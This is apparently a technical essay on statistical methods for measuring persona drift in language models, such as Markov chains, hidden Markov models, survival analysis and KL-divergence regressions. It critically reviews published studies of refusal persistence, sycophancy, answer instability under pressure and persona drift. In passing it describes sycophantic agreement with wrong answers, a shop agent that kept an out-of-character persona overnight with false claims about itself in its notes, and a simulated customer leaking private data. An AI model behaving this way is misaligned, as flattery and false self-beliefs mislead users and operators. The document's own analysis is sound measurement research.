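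One remedy is to count a switch only if the new state lasts for some minimum time. *Real-time observation of ligand-induced allosteric transitions in a PDZ domain* (2020) required a protein to stay in its new state for one nanosecond. Requiring a new persona to last two turns would remove most isolated mistakes, but also any real departure that lasts only one turn.

A *hidden Markov model* keeps the short episodes. It assumes that an unseen state follows a Markov chain and that each label is a noisy observation of that state. It estimates the switching rates and the labeling error rates together, and it can separate them because personas persist from turn to turn, unlike labeling errors. In the example, labels ten turns apart have a correlation of 0.49, whereas a plain two-state chain with the apparent switching rates would give 0.005.

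Fitting these models can be difficult. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried the standard method, Baum–Welch, on artificial sequences in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. It converged slowly and often unreliably, even when given the correct number of hidden states. Language models that read the sequence predicted its next symbol better, but these predictions don't provide the switching rates. For personas, a sample of turns carefully labeled by humans would help, because it lets us measure the judge's error rate directly.

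Researchers can also work without the judge. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) looks for hidden states in a model's internal activity at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. Researchers would still have to establish whether such a state corresponds to a persona.

### Pooling unlike rollouts creates false persistence

Suppose half of all rollouts have a prompt that produces out-of-character turns 10% of the time, and the rest have one that produces them 90% of the time. Turns within each rollout are independent, so one turn has no effect on the next. But if we pool the counts, the chance of an out-of-character turn is 82% after another out-of-character turn and only 18% after an in-character one. The pooled chain has a long-run share of 50%, which is the correct average across rollouts but doesn't describe any individual rollout.

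Economists have studied this problem for decades. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, either because unemployment itself harms their prospects or because they differed from other people all along. The classic treatment is Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). In a labour-market survey of 5,097 people, *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) found that ignoring lasting differences between people roughly doubled the estimated effect of the past on the present. *A dynamic ordered logit model with fixed effects* (2020) found that allowing for such differences cut the estimated persistence of self-reported health to a third, although a strong effect remained.

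Economists handle this by giving each person, or here each rollout, its own underlying tendency. Long rollouts allow these tendencies to be estimated directly, but short ones require special methods. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) develops such methods for choices among several alternatives. A simpler check is to shuffle the order of the labels within each rollout and count again. In the example, the 82% would barely change, showing that it doesn't depend on the order of the turns. If there were real carryover between turns, shuffling would remove most of it.

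Shuffling does not help if the circumstances change during a rollout. A run of questions about weapons will produce a run of refusals even from a model with no memory. To control for this, Simhi and colleagues used one Llama model and compared its answers to the same question after different preceding behaviour. The probabilities of staying in each of the two states then summed to 1.17 and 1.05 on their two refusal datasets, where 1 means no carryover. Without this control, the average sums across three models were 1.57 and 1.59. The comparison is imperfect because the controlled test used fewer questions and fewer models, but it suggests that similar neighbouring questions caused much of the apparent persistence.

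A model's past behaviour can also affect its later behaviour through the user's responses. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) separates the direct effect of past outcomes from their effect on later circumstances. In a conversation, an odd reply may provoke the user, whose response may then prompt another odd reply. An estimate of overall drift should include this indirect effect, but the effect may not carry over to other users.

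### Rollouts that end early cut off long stays

In the 40 rollouts, the eight completed stays outside the Assistant persona lasted two turns each. Averaging only these stays would give a 50% chance of returning on each turn and a long-run share outside the persona of 0.6%. The four unfinished stays are *censored*, meaning we know only their minimum length. Dividing the eight returns by all 200 turns outside the persona, including those in unfinished stays, gives the 4% chance of returning used above.

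But that division assumes that the chance of returning stays constant during an episode. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can test this. A Kaplan–Meier curve is built from the fraction of stays still under observation at each length that continue past it. Multiplying these fractions up to a given length gives the share of stays that last beyond it. Here, one third last beyond two turns, and none of those end during the next 44. With a constant 4% chance of returning per turn, 92% would have lasted beyond two turns and 15% beyond 46.

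The rollouts seem to contain both brief and entrenched stays, and a hidden Markov model can give each kind its own state. The entrenched state has 184 turns and no returns, so the upper bound on its chance of returning is 3/184, or 1.6% per turn. If we take the other rates at face value, the long-run share outside ranges from about 6%, if the return chance is at that upper bound, to 100%, if it is zero. The interval of 3% to 16% relied on an average return chance that fitted neither kind of stay.

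Departure rates can vary over a rollout too. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials modelled on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. An agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps, which ended the trial, or wait until the end for a bigger one. About 6% took the small reward at the first step. Had that rate applied at every step, 28% would have waited until the end, but 82% did. They therefore fitted a hazard model, which estimates a separate risk for each step and how much conditions such as an assigned age raise or lower it. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the same approach to the first wrong answer in conversations of up to eight turns. Both studies cover only the first failure, so they can't be used to estimate a return rate.

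Censoring is a bigger problem when the reason for stopping is related to the persona. In the earlier example with jokes and entrenched departures, the model spent 34% of its turns outside the Assistant persona. If users give up after ten turns with an out-of-character model, the counts include most of the jokes but only the beginnings of the entrenched episodes, and the estimated share falls to just under 10%. Simulated conversations can have this problem too. Luo and Laban ended theirs when a detector picked up, for example, the simulated client saying goodbye, and a drifted persona might do that sooner or later than the original. Running every rollout to a fixed length avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, researchers can at least record why each rollout stopped.

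### Checks before extrapolating

The most direct way to check for lock-in is to start rollouts in different personas. The groups should converge if there is a single long-run mixture, but stay apart under lock-in. At the estimated rates of 0.32% per turn for leaving the Assistant persona and 4% for returning, 7.2% of rollouts that began in the Assistant persona would be outside it after 100 turns, and 8.4% of those that began outside. Starting rollouts outside the Assistant persona would also make the estimate of the return rate much more precise, since about 39 of 40 should return at least once within 100 turns.

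The starting persona has to be realistic, though. An instruction to play a villain stays in the context and may keep the model in that role, while a persona the model drifted into may have nothing comparable to sustain it. Researchers can avoid this problem by restarting from saved contexts in which the model had already drifted on its own.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-state chain to ten-round discussions between two copies of a model. The predicted share of agreeing pairs differed from the observed share by 7 percentage points on average. All the pairs analysed began in disagreement, so the fit does not show whether pairs that began in agreement would end up at the same level of agreement.

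Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch write in the roundtable that protein simulations usually start from unrepresentative shapes, and that the calculated long-run shares then tend to resemble the shares in the data. They recommend keeping only the states that the simulations both enter and leave, which brought the results for one protein closer to those of a very long simulation. Doing the same for personas would be a mistake, because it would discard the personas that rollouts enter and never leave, which are the ones researchers look for when studying lock-in.

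Multi-step transitions provide a second check. In a Markov chain, the matrix for two steps is the one-step matrix multiplied by itself. The chance that a rollout now outside the Assistant persona will be in it two turns later should therefore be

*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*b* = 7.8%.

The first term covers returning at once and remaining, and the second covers returning one turn later. In the 40 rollouts with brief and entrenched stays, the observed two-turn figure is 16 out of 196, or 8.2%, which appears to fit the chain very well. For ten turns later, the chain predicts 33%, but the observed figure is 16 out of 164, or 10%, assuming that no brief stay fell in the last ten turns, so a two-step check alone would have missed the entrenched stays.

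Chemists call this comparison the Chapman–Kolmogorov test and usually run it over many steps. Even models of well-studied proteins don't always pass. In one model of a small protein from *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023), the folded states passed perfectly, but the two main unfolded states passed only roughly. *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) tests hidden Markov models similarly, by using them to predict behaviour at lags longer than the one used to fit them.

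A related check repeats the whole estimate at several time lags. Let *a*τ and *b*τ be the chances of being in the opposite state τ turns later, and let λ = 1 − *a*τ − *b*τ. The *implied timescale* is

*t* = −τ / ln λ.

It measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades, and in a Markov chain it is the same at every lag. With the judge who mislabels 5% of Model 2's turns, it is not:

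| Lag, in turns | Implied timescale, in turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 40 |
| Correct value | 49.5 |

A timescale that rises with the lag suggests that the labels miss something persistent. Chemists therefore build their model at the lag where the timescale levels off. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) explains that even a constant timescale does not prove that the process is Markovian. For this reason, chemists also run the Chapman–Kolmogorov test.

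Researchers can also test whether earlier turns help predict the next one once the current turn is known. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a chain whose next state depends only on the current turn with one whose next state depends on the last two turns, and penalises the second for its extra parameters. This comparison rejected the simpler chain on all 15 artificial datasets with two-turn memory, while a test based only on how long runs took to succeed rejected it on none. The evidence for the procedure comes from simulated and controlled runs, so its performance on the logs of deployed agents is unknown.

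Switching rates may also change as the context grows. One can test this by comparing early and late turns, but twelve departures are too few. If nine fell in the first half of the turns and three in the second, that would be weak evidence of a change, because a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

*Markov state models revisited* (2026) shows that a single transition matrix can give biased results even with unlimited data, because one state may contain configurations with very different futures, as with the jokes and entrenched departures. The long-run share avoids this bias if the turns already come from the long-run mixture, but when every rollout starts in the Assistant persona, they do so only after the mixing time, which isn't known in advance. The lag checks can't establish the mixing time, because no lag can be longer than the rollout.

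## Markov chains fitted to conversations

Most Markov chains fitted to conversations describe behaviours simpler than personas, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a partner. Software can label these behaviours easily, so the studies can count thousands of transitions. Their results show how well two-state chains fit real language models and how a pattern in the questions can look like persistence in the model.

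### Refusals, sycophancy and false statements

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi and colleagues studied three behaviours with two datasets each. For false statements they used trivia questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and for refusals they used mostly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. The third behaviour was sycophancy, or going along with the user instead of the facts. In the dataset S-neg, the user claims expertise and proposes a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. In S-pos, the user proposes the right answer but claims to be usually wrong, and a sycophantic model fails to confirm the answer.

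Three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) each held 100 conversations of 20 turns on every dataset. Simhi and colleagues labelled each turn as showing the behaviour or not, then counted the transitions from one turn to the next. As before, the trace, which is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state, measures carryover, and a trace of 1 means there is none. The table gives their averages over the three models, and its last column applies the two-state formula to those averages.

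| Dataset | Behaviour | Chance of staying with it | Chance of staying without it | Trace | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | False statement | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 70% |
| TriviaQA | False statement | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 36% |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 77% |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 73% |
| S-pos | Sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 34% |
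| S-neg | Sycophancy | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 13% |

For SORRY-Bench, the chance of starting to refuse is 0.33 and the chance of stopping is 0.10, so the long-run share of refusals is 0.33/0.43, or 77%. The models actually refused in 73% of turns. For S-neg, the calculated and observed shares are both 13%.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the Markov model than it looks. Within a conversation, the number of switches into refusal and the number out of it can differ by at most one. If they are equal, the formula returns the observed share, whatever process produced the labels. The match does suggest that refusals did not become much more or less common during the conversations. Part of the four-point gap on SORRY-Bench may come from averaging the models before applying the formula. If the three models had chances of 0.53, 0.67 and 0.81 of continuing to comply, which fits the reported spread,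 their separate long-run shares would average 75%.

The fitted chains quickly approach their long-run distribution from any starting state. On SORRY-Bench, a run of refusals lasts 10 turns on average and a run of compliance lasts three, and the share of refusals comes within one percentage point of its long-run value after eight turns. On S-neg this takes three turns. If the chains are accurate, 20 turns are more than enough to get this close to the long-run share.

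The long-run shares depend partly on the set-up. Each conversation began with an example exchange that stayed in the context throughout, and for the refusal datasets this example was a refusal. The models also used greedy sampling, so the same list of questions would always produce the same conversation. All the randomness therefore comes from the choice of questions, and a 77% long-run share depends on SORRY-Bench as well as the models.

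Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They left out the refusal datasets because the companies' filters intervene in such requests.

| Dataset | Trace, GPT-5 | Trace, Claude Opus 4.5 | Trace, average of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| TriviaQA | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| S-pos | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| S-neg | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

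Without carryover, the standard error of a trace is about one over the square root of the number of transitions, or 0.02 for the roughly 1,900 transitions in 100 conversations of 20 turns. If the two closed models had as many transitions, four of their eight traces are hard to distinguish from 1, the value expected without carryover. Their carryover is clear on S-pos and Natural Questions. The open models showed the strongest effect on refusals, which has not been tested in the two closed models.

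### Similar questions or a persistent model

Simhi and colleagues built the conversations by placing each question next to the most similar unused one. This ordering can create apparent persistence even in a model with no memory. They repeated the experiment with the questions in random order. The table compares the results with those of the same-question test on Llama described earlier.

| Dataset | Trace, similar neighbours | Trace, shuffled | Trace, same question (Llama only) | Long-run share, similar neighbours | Long-run share, shuffled |
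|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 70% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 36% | 35% |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 77% | 73% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 73% | 67% |
| S-pos | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 34% | 35% |
| S-neg | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 13% | 12% |

Shuffling lowered the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06, which removed about four fifths of the apparent carryover. The long-run shares, calculated the same way as before, moved by at most six points. We would expect both results if most questions have a fixed outcome, because reordering fixed outcomes breaks up the runs without changing how often each outcome occurs.

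Simhi and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a model's history influences it only while the conversation stays on one topic. They report that conversations alternating between two topics behaved like shuffled ones. When the previous question shared the current topic but the one before it did not, the results resembled those of fully coherent conversations. But both results would also follow if models simply give similar answers to similar questions.

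The same-question test is better evidence, and it shows some carryover. Most of the excess over 1 disappears for refusals, but more of it remains for sycophancy. A plausible reason is that a request's topic, such as explosives, helps predict whether the model will refuse, but a trivia question's topic doesn't help predict whether the model will give in to the user.

Another result also suggests that the question usually decides. Among the SORRY-Bench questions that Llama met more than once, only 9.7% ever received both a refusal and a compliant answer. For S-pos, 33% of repeated questions received both kinds of answer. (A question that came up only twice had little opportunity to show a change, so these figures may understate the effect of context.)

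The traces from the two tests are only roughly comparable. One comes from Llama alone, while the other averages three models that differed considerably on refusals. The same-question test drew on 200 questions per dataset, instead of up to 5,000, so that questions would recur. This probably made neighbours less similar. The test also kept only questions that had followed both states, which excludes any request that always came after a refusal.

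The researchers also did not assign the preceding answer at random. Conversations that reach the same question may have started at different points in the list, and their earlier history could affect both the preceding answer and the next one. Researchers could avoid this problem by editing only the preceding answer, as Sinha and colleagues did with arithmetic errors.

### What earlier turns add

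The fitted chain uses only the last turn, so it ignores the weaker influence of the two turns before it. This can make the chain's mixing time too short without changing the long-run share.

Suppose a model has a 72% chance of refusing again after one refusal and a 92% chance after two or more in a row. After complying, it has a 33% chance of refusing on the next turn. Runs of refusals still average 10 turns, so counting single transitions gives the same probabilities as on SORRY-Bench, 0.90 for staying in refusal and 0.67 for staying in compliance. The long-run share of refusals is also still 77%, but it now takes 12 turns instead of eight to come within one percentage point of that share.

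Similar questions could also produce the longer effects. Two refusals in a row are stronger evidence of a cluster of harmful requests than a single refusal is, so a third is more likely even if the model has no memory.

### The "geometric trap"

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carryover in the open models' internal activity. They recorded the activity at the first token of each answer, averaged it separately over turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle ranged from 6 degrees for Qwen on TriviaQA to 67 degrees for Llama on SORRY-Bench. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues describe a model with widely separated states as geometrically trapped by its past.

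A wide angle isn't enough to keep a model in its state. When the conversations were shuffled, Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench stayed about the same, at 69 degrees, but the average trace on that dataset fell to 1.09. A wide angle may just indicate that the model represents refusing and complying very differently.

The trap also implies that when a model's behaviour switches, its activity should move only part of the way to the new state. On average it covered 77% of the angle, but on SORRY-Bench, where carryover was among the strongest, it covered 94%. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause.

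### Predicting later turns

A stricter test of a chain is whether it predicts how the share of conversations in each state changes from turn to turn. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times. The chain's two states were a correct and an incorrect answer. They estimated the switching rates on 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest.

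For mathematics problems with the prompt "Think again", the predicted accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's accuracy never fell more than 10.6 points below its starting value, so the prediction error was over a third of the largest drop. The study reports no error bars, and the language models it tested are now old.

The long-run figures are extrapolations well beyond the observed turns. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but its calculated long-run accuracy is 25.8%. A two-state chain that starts at 41.4%, falls to 36.4% after nine follow-ups and converges to 25.8% needs about 64 follow-ups to come within one point of its long-run value. If the model would never change its answers to some questions, the decline would stop much earlier.

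The user's pressure caused most of the drift. When He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without any follow-up phrase, its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy instead rose by about two points from about 10%. They suggest that random switching could explain this, since a model that is nearly always wrong will sometimes switch to the right answer. A model that guessed at random among five options on every turn would settle at 20% accuracy. So accuracy can move towards its long-run level even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve.

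### Single words as states

In all these conversations, a two-state label leaves out most of the context. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this by making the state a single word. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 through Z = 26), such as WIZARDS, and asked for another. The prompt contained no earlier words, so the next word could depend only on the current one, which makes the process a Markov chain by design.

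GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words in 20,000 attempts. Observed transitions connect 630 of these words, so that each can be reached from every other. If no transition leaves this group for good, the chain has a single long-run mixture, though it could take very long to reach that mixture if some words are connected only by rare transitions. The other 15 words appeared as outputs but were never used as starting words, so it is unknown what the model would have produced next. This hardly matters for words, but in a study of personas, such unexplored states would be the places to look for lock-in.

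Other models behaved very differently on the same task. Song and colleagues started 100 chains from different words and ran each for ten steps. Of the chains, 89 reached the word ATTITUDE with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 99 did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini then mostly alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE.

The long-run share of ATTITUDE for Claude depends on how the analysis counts failed attempts. In 3,542 attempts starting from that word, Claude produced a different valid word only 62 times, and from those words its recorded next word was always ATTITUDE. If a failed attempt counts as staying on the same word, ATTITUDE has a long-run share of 98%. If only successful moves count, the chain alternates between ATTITUDE and another word, and the share is 50%. Researchers studying agents face the same choice when an agent produces an error or an empty message.

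Song and colleagues mainly wanted to test a property called *detailed balance*. In the long run, the flow between any two states is then the same in both directions:

π(*f*) × *P*(*f* → *g*) = π(*g*) × *P*(*g* → *f*),

where π is a state's long-run share and *P* is the chance of a transition. A two-state chain always has this property. With three states, it rules out a net circulation, for example from the Assistant persona to a companion, then to a villain and back to the Assistant more often than the other way round. If personas had this property, the direct switches between two of them would be enough to calculate the ratio of their long-run shares.

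The evidence supports detailed balance as an approximation. Song and colleagues fitted a score to each word and checked whether differences in score matched the ratios of forward to backward transition probabilities. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.15 when they randomised the destinations and 0.90 on simulated data that obeyed detailed balance. An agent that searched for mathematical formulas reached 0.92. But the correlation was only 0.37 for a GPT-5 Nano agent whose states were random strings of digits, so detailed balance does not hold in general for processes driven by language models.

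### Agreement between two copies of a model

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* applies a two-state chain to discussions between two copies of the same model, which either agree or disagree in each round. System prompts gave the copies opposing views on a choice between two options, such as whether to prioritise a manager's goal or avoiding harm. The copies then argued for ten rounds, ending each reply with A or B. Simhi and colleagues used Ministral, Qwen and Gemma models and five sets of scenarios, and analysed the discussions that began in disagreement.

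Within individual discussions, a linear measure of agreement in a copy's internal activity was erratic, reversing direction at more than half of the turns on average. Averaged over many discussions, however, the measure usually followed a smooth curve related to the share of agreeing pairs. This is the study's evidence for its claim that a simple structure emerges only in the aggregate.

The chain predicted the share of agreeing pairs with an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for a chain that also used the state before last and 12.2 for a constant share. The constant is a weak baseline because every discussion started in disagreement and agreement then generally became more common, so any rising curve of about the right height would have beaten it.

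An average error of 7 points is also compatible with lock-in. Suppose that 40% of pairs have a 30% chance of reaching agreement in each round and, once they agree, never disagree again, while the other 60% never agree. In the long run, 40% of pairs would agree. A chain fitted to the pooled transitions would contain no moves from agreement back to disagreement, so it would predict 100% agreement in the long run. Yet its predictions for the nine rounds after the first would be off by only 6 points on average.

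The three models seem to differ in this respect. Each Ministral copy changed its answer 2.5 times per discussion on average, so permanent settlement does not describe its behaviour well. Gemma copies changed theirs only 0.26 times on average, and 61% of Gemma's discussions that began in disagreement also ended in it. In several scenario sets, Gemma's internal measures fell into two groups, one moving towards agreement and a larger one staying where it was. This pattern is closer to the invented example than to a population in which every pair has the same switching rates.

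The labels also hide some changes. In 48% of Ministral's discussions, both copies changed their answer in the same round at least once. If they disagreed before, they swapped sides and the state is still "disagreement". One published discussion, about what hourly rate a model should charge for solving world hunger, contains such a swap. Both copies argued for charging money from the beginning, but one ended its first reply with the letter of the option to work unpaid. A judge who read the arguments would probably have recorded agreement from the first round.

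Three turns after a copy changed its answer to match its partner's, its internal activity was still distinguishable from that of copies that had agreed from the start. If the copy is also more likely to change its answer again during those turns, the single state "agreement" combines two different probabilities of leaving it.

### From these states to personas

The word experiment most closely resembles an agent that starts each step from a short summary of its work. Song and colleagues argue that agents running far beyond their context window are approximately memoryless because they work this way. But a summary can hold far more than one word, including an agent's false belief about who it is, so researchers studying such an agent would almost never see the same state twice. They would have to group the summaries under persona labels, which brings back the problem that the word task avoids.

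Giving up an assigned view is a small departure from an assigned persona, so the agreement study is relevant to persona drift. However, an operator who assigns a persona usually wants the model to keep it, whereas the prompt in every round of this study told the copies that it was natural and good to revise their position in response to strong arguments. The switching rates therefore partly measure how readily the models act on that encouragement.

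Refusal is a poor proxy for persona, because the Assistant persona refuses some requests and helps with others. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb and then gives a cake recipe moves from refusing to complying, but its persona is the same. Sycophancy is more like a character trait, and it kept more of its carryover when the question stayed the same, but the highest trace in that test was 1.20. In a two-state chain with this trace, the current state's influence falls to a fifth of its previous value each turn and is below 1% after three turns. Carryover that weak could not sustain an episode like the shop agent's, which lasted overnight and through many messages. If such episodes are common, something other than the last turn's label must maintain them, perhaps the false claims the agent has written into its own context and notes.

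## Measured distance from a reference model over successive turns

Researchers can measure how far a model's predictions are from those of a reference model at each turn of a conversation, instead of labeling each turn. *Drift No More?*, by Dongre and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Adobe Research, tracks this distance in a rewriting task and in simulated customer conversations, and concludes that drift settles at a stable level. The regressions behind this conclusion appear to use only eight turns each, which weakens what would otherwise be direct evidence of a long-run level of drift.

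### What the distance measures

At every turn, the test model and the reference, GPT-4.1, read the same conversation, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × ln[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

where *q*(*y*) is the test model's probability for the token *y*, *p*(*y*) is the reference model's, and the sum covers all tokens. In words, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities when the test model picks the tokens. Suppose a letter can begin only with "Dear" or "Hey". If the test model gives these words 80% and 20%, and the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions.

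A Llama model and GPT-4.1 make different predictions even in a fresh conversation, so part of the distance between them isn't drift. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) avoids this fixed gap by comparing a model with itself. It presents the same text in different roles, such as the user's or the assistant's, and measures how much the model's predictions change. A study of drift could compare a model late in a conversation with the same model in a fresh one.

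The distance can also stay small while the test model drifts, because GPT-4.1 reads the test model's earlier replies and may drift with it. The trading agents that continued a weaker agent's drift suggest that this can happen.

Llama, Qwen and GPT models divide text into different tokens, so comparing their probabilities requires a common list of tokens. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026), which measures how retraining for search changes a model's language, keeps only the original text tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Dongre and colleagues do not describe such a step, and some of their distances are surprisingly large. A divergence of 15 for a single token would mean that GPT-4.1 typically assigns the test model's choices a probability about three million times lower than the test model does. The figures may be sums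 over many tokens, or they may depend on how the researchers treated tokens missing from one model's list.

### Rewriting under pressure and simulated customers

In the rewriting task, a model had to summarise a passage in exactly three bullet points and 100 to 200 words, with a formal academic tone. Each later turn added a conflicting request, first for a slightly more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and so on until turn 8. In some runs, a reminder repeated the constraints at turns 3 and 6.

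The distance from GPT-4.1 fluctuated around a different level for each model and did not grow steadily, even though the pressure grew steadily. In a published example with a 130-word limit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 and 160 words on two turns and returned to 125 after a reminder. But the printed replies contain only about 20 to 35 words, so the example can only be an illustration.

The simulated customers were closer to assigned personas, because each was a language model with a profile and a goal, such as booking a flight. They talked to an agent in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline service. One customer told the agent its date of birth despite instructions to keep it private. Customers received reminders of their goals at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 scored their replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the profile, the goal and the conversation. The table gives averages over all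 turns.

| Customer model | KL, no reminders | KL, reminders | Judge score, no reminders | Judge score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders lowered the average distance by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%. These averages include the three turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns was probably larger. In some cases the effect did not last, and the distance rose again after a reminder.

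The paper contains a second set of results on a very different scale, in which reminders cut the distance for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.42 to 0.29 and raised its score from 4.1 to 4.6. Reminders helped in both sets, but it is hard to see how both can describe the same quantity.

With reminders, two of the three models gave replies that were slightly less similar in meaning to GPT-4.1's, even though their scores from the judge rose. The judge's scores are probably the better evidence, because a customer can pursue its goal well without talking like GPT-4.1.

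### A pull that noise can imitate

Dongre and colleagues describe the distance *D* at turn *t* with a recurrence, a rule that gives each value from the one before:

*D*(*t* + 1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + noise − effect of any reminder.

The function *g* is the restoring term. If it lowers large distances and raises small ones, the distance hovers around an equilibrium. To show that the distance stays bounded, they assume that the gap from this equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each turn, apart from noise. But this assumes the pull whose existence is in question, so the case for it has to come from the data. (Their bound also fails when reminders outweigh the noise, because it eventually requires an absolute gap to be smaller than a negative number.)

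They therefore regressed the change in distance on the distance itself:

*D*(*t* + 1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*) + noise.

A negative slope *b* means that large distances tend to fall. The expected change is zero at a distance of −*a*/*b*, which is the estimated equilibrium.

| Model | Reminders | Slope *b* | Equilibrium −*a*/*b* | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 | −0.321 |
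| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.893 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −0.821 |

All six slopes are negative, which Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force, but pure noise also gives a negative slope. Suppose the distance at each turn is a fixed level plus an independent random amount with mean zero. The next turn is then on average at the fixed level, so the expected change is −3 after a turn that is 3 above the level and +2 after a turn that is 2 below it. The slope is exactly −1, although no turn influences the next.

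Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, because the same measurement appears on both sides of the regression. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level...* (Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini, 2022) demonstrates it with two independent lists of 50 random numbers. The lists had a correlation of −0.04 with each other, but the first list had a correlation of −0.67 with the change from the first to the second. Over many repetitions, the latter correlation averages −0.71, which gives an R² of 0.5. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B both have a slope close to −1 and an R² of 0.49, almost exactly what independent noise would give.

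The GPT-4.1 rows compare the reference model with itself, so they serve as an unintended control. Any distance in these rows should be measurement noise, yet the regression gives a slope of −0.957. The estimated equilibrium of 1.8 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself stayed below 0.05.

A slope of −1 still shows that deviations don't accumulate. Rearranging the regression gives *D*(*t* + 1) = *a* + (1 + *b*) × *D*(*t*) + noise, so 1 + *b* is the part of a deviation that carries over to the next turn, and at *b* = −1 that part is zero. But such a slope gives no sign of a pull that works over several turns, and the equilibrium estimate then adds little to a simple average. At exactly −1, the estimate equals the average distance from turn 2 onwards.

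The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders contradicts the theory. A linear model settles only if *b* is between −2 and 0, and here *b* is −2.444. The carryover is 1 − 2.444 = −1.444, so a distance that starts 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it after one turn, 2.1 above it after two, and 13 below it after seven. This is probably because reminders at two of the eight turns pushed the distance down and it then rebounded, while the regression treats all turns alike.

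Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. This is probably not a real increase, because the fitted lines typically miss the value at each turn by 4 to 5.

### How little eight turns can show

The rank correlations reveal how much data each regression used. With seven pairs of values and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 1/28, and all six in the table are. For example, −0.321 is −9/28 and −0.893 is −25/28. Each regression therefore seems to use the seven changes in one eight-turn series, perhaps an average over several conversations. (The paper describes all the correlations as below −0.7, but two of them are not.)

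If so, the slope of −1.049 for Llama-3.1-70B has a standard error of about 0.47 and a 95% interval of −2.3 to 0.2. Dongre and colleagues resampled whole conversations and found that the slopes stayed negative in every setting, but resampling doesn't remove a bias present in every conversation.

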